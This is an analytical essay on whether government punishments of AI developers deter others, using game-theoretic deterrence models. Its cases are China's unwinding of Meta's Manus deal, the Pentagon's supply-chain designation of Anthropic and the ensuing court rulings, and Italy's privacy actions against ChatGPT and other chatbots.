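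China also had a reason to block the sale even if no other founder had been watching. According to Semafor, Beijing doesn't want companies that grew up on Chinese engineering talent to rebrand abroad and take valuable inventions with them. If Beijing cares enough about losing one such company to an American rival, it is a strong incumbent, and deterring other founders is an additional benefit.

Manus's two founders were in China and could not leave, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertising, so officials had some leverage to enforce the order. It still seemed hard to enforce, since Manus had left the country, and AsiaOne thought officials had limited leverage over Meta because Facebook and Instagram don't operate in China. Meta said the purchase had complied fully with the law, but did not fight the order. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based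 Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reported that Meta barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems from the beginning of June.

On 11 August Manus announced that it would soon be independent again and that some user data generated since the purchase would have to be deleted, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that by early September the separation was complete and the founding team was back in charge.

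China therefore undid the entry as well as punishing it, which Selten's chain store can't count on doing. But Manus employees had worked in Meta's Singapore offices for months, and the order could not erase what Meta's engineers had learned from them. The order also did not bring Manus back to China, since CNA still described the company as Singapore-based in August.

### What other Chinese founders took from it

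Dan Wang, China director at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told The Straits Times that "this road is over" for Chinese companies disguising themselves as Singaporean. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong disagreed. He called Manus an extreme outlier, because most Chinese companies expanding abroad set up a second headquarters or an international subsidiary, and few try so thoroughly to erase their origins.

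Several people who spoke to Semafor thought Manus and Meta had simply handled the deal badly. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI, said a move to Singapore was supposed to be a planned business strategy, not a last-minute step. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said any normal person in the field would have known that a sale to Meta risked angering Beijing.

If Wang is right, the next founder whose company began in China can't escape by moving it. Shao and Chan's reading implies that the founder still can, by moving early, keeping some ties to China and not selling to an American giant. Newcomers faced a similar puzzle with the British shipping cartels, which fought only some entrants. The order would be easier to interpret if a Chinese-founded company that had relocated slowly and openly then tried to sell to an American buyer.

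Semafor cites a report in *The Information* that Moonshot AI (the developer of Kimi K2.6), StepFun and DeepRoute.ai were considering dismantling their overseas holding structures. Doing so would be the response China wanted, but the report appeared within about a week of the order, and the companies may not follow through.

Investors grew more careful too. Tan Yinglan, who runs the Singapore venture capital firm Insignia, told The Straits Times that the order was slowing cross-border investment. Dai Menghao, a Shanghai lawyer whose clients are mostly considering Singapore, expected companies to be more careful but did not think Beijing would bar them from going.

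The greatest harm to China may come from founders who respond in ways the government did not intend. Chong, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thinks some will stay in China and remain small, some will hide their origins more elaborately, and some will take their ideas abroad from the start. He considers the last group a bigger problem for China. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, also expected founders to leave earlier than they had planned. "If they don't leave China in time, they might never leave," he said.

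They would have a strong financial reason to go. American AI start-ups raised nearly $270 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than 13 times as much as Chinese ones, according to KPMG figures that AsiaOne quotes.

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the share of entrants that can't be deterred, γ, is fixed before the game begins. But a Chinese founder can choose to join that group by setting up abroad before there is any company, office or code in China for the state to hold. If enough founders do so, the order against Manus will have increased γ, and the state will have to fight more often to keep its reputation. Exit bans could still catch founders who come home to visit, but the fear of a ban gives them another reason to stay away.

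### Anthropic's two limits

The American dispute was about the terms of a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the relationship broke down. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on how the military could use Claude and to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

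Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance AI would make possible when they wrote existing law. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the concerns understandable but would not let a supplier have a veto over the military.

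Supporters of the Pentagon have made its case more fully. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical technology. This is a serious argument for choosing another supplier, since officers planning an operation need to know they may use their software for it. It is a weaker argument for stopping other companies from doing business with Anthropic.

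Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to accept. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

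Hegseth formalized the designations in early March under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures that month. Lin (2026) noted that her order left the Pentagon free to replace Claude with another company's model. According to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban stood regardless. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case.

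The two courts then reached opposite results, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains:

| Question | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Could Anthropic tamper with the model? | It had no access once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, which was no riskier than other companies' models | It trained the model and could in theory push updates, which was enough |
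| Did Anthropic meet the legal definition of a risk? | No | Yes, and the law did not require malice |
| Could the Pentagon act before giving Anthropic a proper hearing? | No, since it had shown no urgency | Yes, because war with Iran began within days |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To retaliate for public criticism | Because contract negotiations had failed |

The different wording of the two statutes explains some of this, but the last row is a disagreement about facts.

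### Whether the Pentagon wanted an audience

Judge Lin found that the measures came from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. No official in the Chinese or Italian case has faced a finding this direct. Lin based her finding partly on the government's own conduct. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger to national security. Immediately after he called it a danger, the Pentagon kept negotiating and told Anthropic that "we are very close here".

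The scale of the punishment supports her. When she suspended the measures in March, she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Ending the contract would have settled the dispute with Anthropic, so anything the government did beyond that needs another explanation, such as anger, a real fear of sabotage or a wish to impress others. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, called her decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

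The judges in Washington were more willing to believe the fear. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work in the ways the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, saw "a spectacular overreach by the government". Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Rao's remark applies to every large AI model, though, so it can't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

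Other developers have to decide which court was right about the Pentagon's motive. A company that refused the same terms could stay safe by keeping quiet if the Pentagon was punishing criticism, but not if it was punishing the refusal itself. Onlookers in Luo and Wolitzky's model also see the fight but not the reason for it.

### What other suppliers did

Hegseth had told his department on 9 January to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so any developer that signed one afterwards was supposed to accept the term that Anthropic refused. At the meeting on 24 February, he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns as Anthropic.

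He said this during a negotiation, when he had good reason to exaggerate. If his claim was true, the other vendors had accepted the Pentagon's position before the Pentagon punished anyone, so the punishment can't have persuaded them, though it could still keep them from changing their minds later.

Within days of the first lawsuits, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and four technology trade associations asked to file another, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. A trade association lets companies object without being named, and employees who sign for themselves don't commit their employer to anything. The briefs could reflect courage or the companies' caution.

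Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in October that its ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties warned that developers might now avoid adopting any safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their brief, which said that "No company can make good on this commitment" to safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes brings a designation. Their fear resembles the problem of the honest mechanic. The military may most want a supplier that knows where its product is likely to fail and says so, but such a supplier is also the most likely to get into an argument about terms.

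Smaller contractors had more to worry about. Companies whose federal contracts include the relevant clauses may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products, report it and stop if the Pentagon directs them to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also asks whether the same reasoning could apply to a logistics company that refuses to send its employees into a war zone without protection.

### What the fight cost both sides

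The Pentagon's most direct loss was a supplier whose model, in Hegseth's own words, had "exquisite capabilities", but it avoided much of this loss by continuing to use Claude. It required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months, and CNBC reported that the military used it to support operations in the war with Iran, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By August the government was also discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model that is good at finding flaws in software.

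This was sensible in wartime, but it weakened the message. Other contractors can see that the Pentagon hesitated to cut off a valuable supplier, whereas a strong incumbent in Kreps and Wilson's model never hesitates. The former officials argued that the exclusion could still deprive the government of advanced AI while it competes with China.

Anthropic gave the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The D.C. Circuit described this in April as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, and they closed their first day of trading 17 per cent above the offer price. They fell back towards that price the next morning, when Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained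 that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two limits the California court described.

The affair may deter some developers and not others, because they differ so much in what they would lose if the Pentagon fought them. To a developer with commercial sales like Anthropic's, it shows that a company can defy the Pentagon and survive, but a start-up that sells mostly to the military could reasonably conclude the opposite.

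The final result was still uncertain in late November. On 13 October Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the almost nine months since Trump's order, other developers had been signing or refusing contracts without knowing whether the government had the power it was claiming.

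### Italy's privacy authority

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, enforces European privacy law. It has far less power than the Chinese state or the Pentagon, but it began acting against AI developers earlier and has faced more of them. In February 2023 it ordered the American company Luka to stop processing Italians' data through its companion chatbot, Replika, because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable users. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

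At the end of March 2023 the authority did the same to ChatGPT. It said that OpenAI had not clearly told users how it collected their data and had no adequate legal basis for using so much personal data to train its models. Italy became the first Western country to suspend the service, according to TuttoTech's *Il Tribunale di Roma ha annullato la multa* (2026).

The authority may have acted simply because it believed the company was breaking the law and enforcing the law is its job, though some people thought it wanted publicity. On the day the ban became known, Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, wrote that if the authority wanted publicity it had succeeded, but that its legal reasoning was thin and hurried. Wery is a lawyer who was judging the quality of an urgent order, and he had no inside knowledge of what the officials intended.

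The ban worked quickly. Assodigitale's *Tribunale Roma blocca maxi sanzione Garante Privacy contro OpenAI* reports that within about a month OpenAI had published more detailed privacy information and added protections for minors. ChatGPT came back in April. TuttoTech says that OpenAI complied only in part, and the investigation continued.

In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* lists four alleged violations: using personal data for training without a valid legal basis, failing to inform people properly, having no system for checking users' ages, and not reporting a March 2023 data breach within 72 hours. The authority also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign on radio, television and the internet. The campaign was for the Italian public, so the clearest audience in the Italian case is users rather than other developers.

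OpenAI appealed, arguing that the fine was far larger than its revenue in Italy at the time. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. It gave no immediate explanation, and the authority declined to comment, according to Reuters' *Un tribunal italien annule l'amende de 15 millions d'euros*.

Diritto.it's *ChatGPT e privacy* attributes the result partly to limits on a national authority's power over a company with no European office, but acknowledges that only the decision is available, without the reasons. If that account is right, the ruling matters for later developers too. Under European privacy law, a company with an establishment in the EU normally deals with the regulator of the country where it is based. Unlike the shopkeepers in Selten's game, who cannot choose which chain store they face, a developer can therefore choose its main regulator by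 choosing where to open an office.

### Developers that came after ChatGPT

The Garante's next well-known target was DeepSeek. It blocked the chatbot in January 2025 after the Chinese companies behind it told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and were not subject to European law. These companies are close to the entrant in the chain-store model that cannot be deterred. The order also could not stop anyone who had downloaded DeepSeek's open-weight models from running them on their own computer.

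Character.AI, an American service that lets people chat with invented characters, is a less extreme example. The authority fined it €158,000 in July 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. It found faults in the privacy information and the age checks, both of which it had criticised in ChatGPT three years earlier. The company had also been late to assess the risks to users' data and to appoint a representative in the EU. If most of this happened after the ban on ChatGPT, one of the most publicised privacy orders in Europe was not enough to make another chatbot company check the same points, but if it happened before, Character.AI had no example to learn from.

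Other developers delayed launches in Europe, though not clearly because of Italy. Questions from Ireland's regulator delayed the European Union launch of Google's chatbot Bard until July 2023.

The authority did not acquiesce after losing to OpenAI, since it continued to fine developers. But Character.AI's fine was about 1 per cent of the OpenAI fine that the court had annulled. This doesn't prove that the authority had become more timid, because the companies are very different in size and the violations may have been less serious. An onlooker might still conclude that a suspension hurts a developer at once, while a fine can be annulled on appeal. In the chain-store game, an incumbent that decides to fight always inflicts the loss. A regulator can lose in court, so it needs a reputation for winning as well as for being willing to fight.

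### Learning from three cases

These three cases show that developers sometimes give in to a government and sometimes refuse. Meta gave up Manus without going to court, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT within about a month, but Anthropic had still not dropped its two limits nine months after the ultimatum.

The cases can't show how many developers obeyed because they had seen someone else punished, since most developers obey most rules anyway. Suppose that a developer would comply nine times in ten if an earlier punishment had frightened it, and eight times in ten if it hadn't. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that deterrence works should raise that estimate to only 53 per cent after seeing one developer comply, and to 59 per cent after seeing three comply. Seeing one developer defy the rule should instead lower the estimate from 50 to 33 per cent. A case like Character.AI's can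 therefore be more informative than several cases of compliance, provided that the company had time to learn from the earlier punishment.

These governments are also well known because they acted. A state that did not act against a developer, and then saw others follow, would leave no court file and few headlines. In each case, something else was also pushing later developers in the same direction. Deals between American and Chinese technology companies had already fallen by 73 per cent between 2021 and 2024, according to *New York Times* figures that Chong cites. A Chinese founder who avoids American buyers in 2026 may therefore be responding to Washington's controls as much as to the order against Manus.

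Comparisons would provide better evidence. Researchers could check whether Chinese AI founders changed where they first register their companies after April 2026, and whether founders in less sensitive industries did the same. Pentagon contracts from before and after February 2026 would show whether other suppliers had already accepted "any lawful use" when the dispute began. Italy offers the clearest comparison, because the same privacy law applies across the European Union but national regulators enforce it differently. If developers had learned to fear the Garante in particular, new chatbots should have reached Italy later than the rest of the EU, or with stricter age checks.
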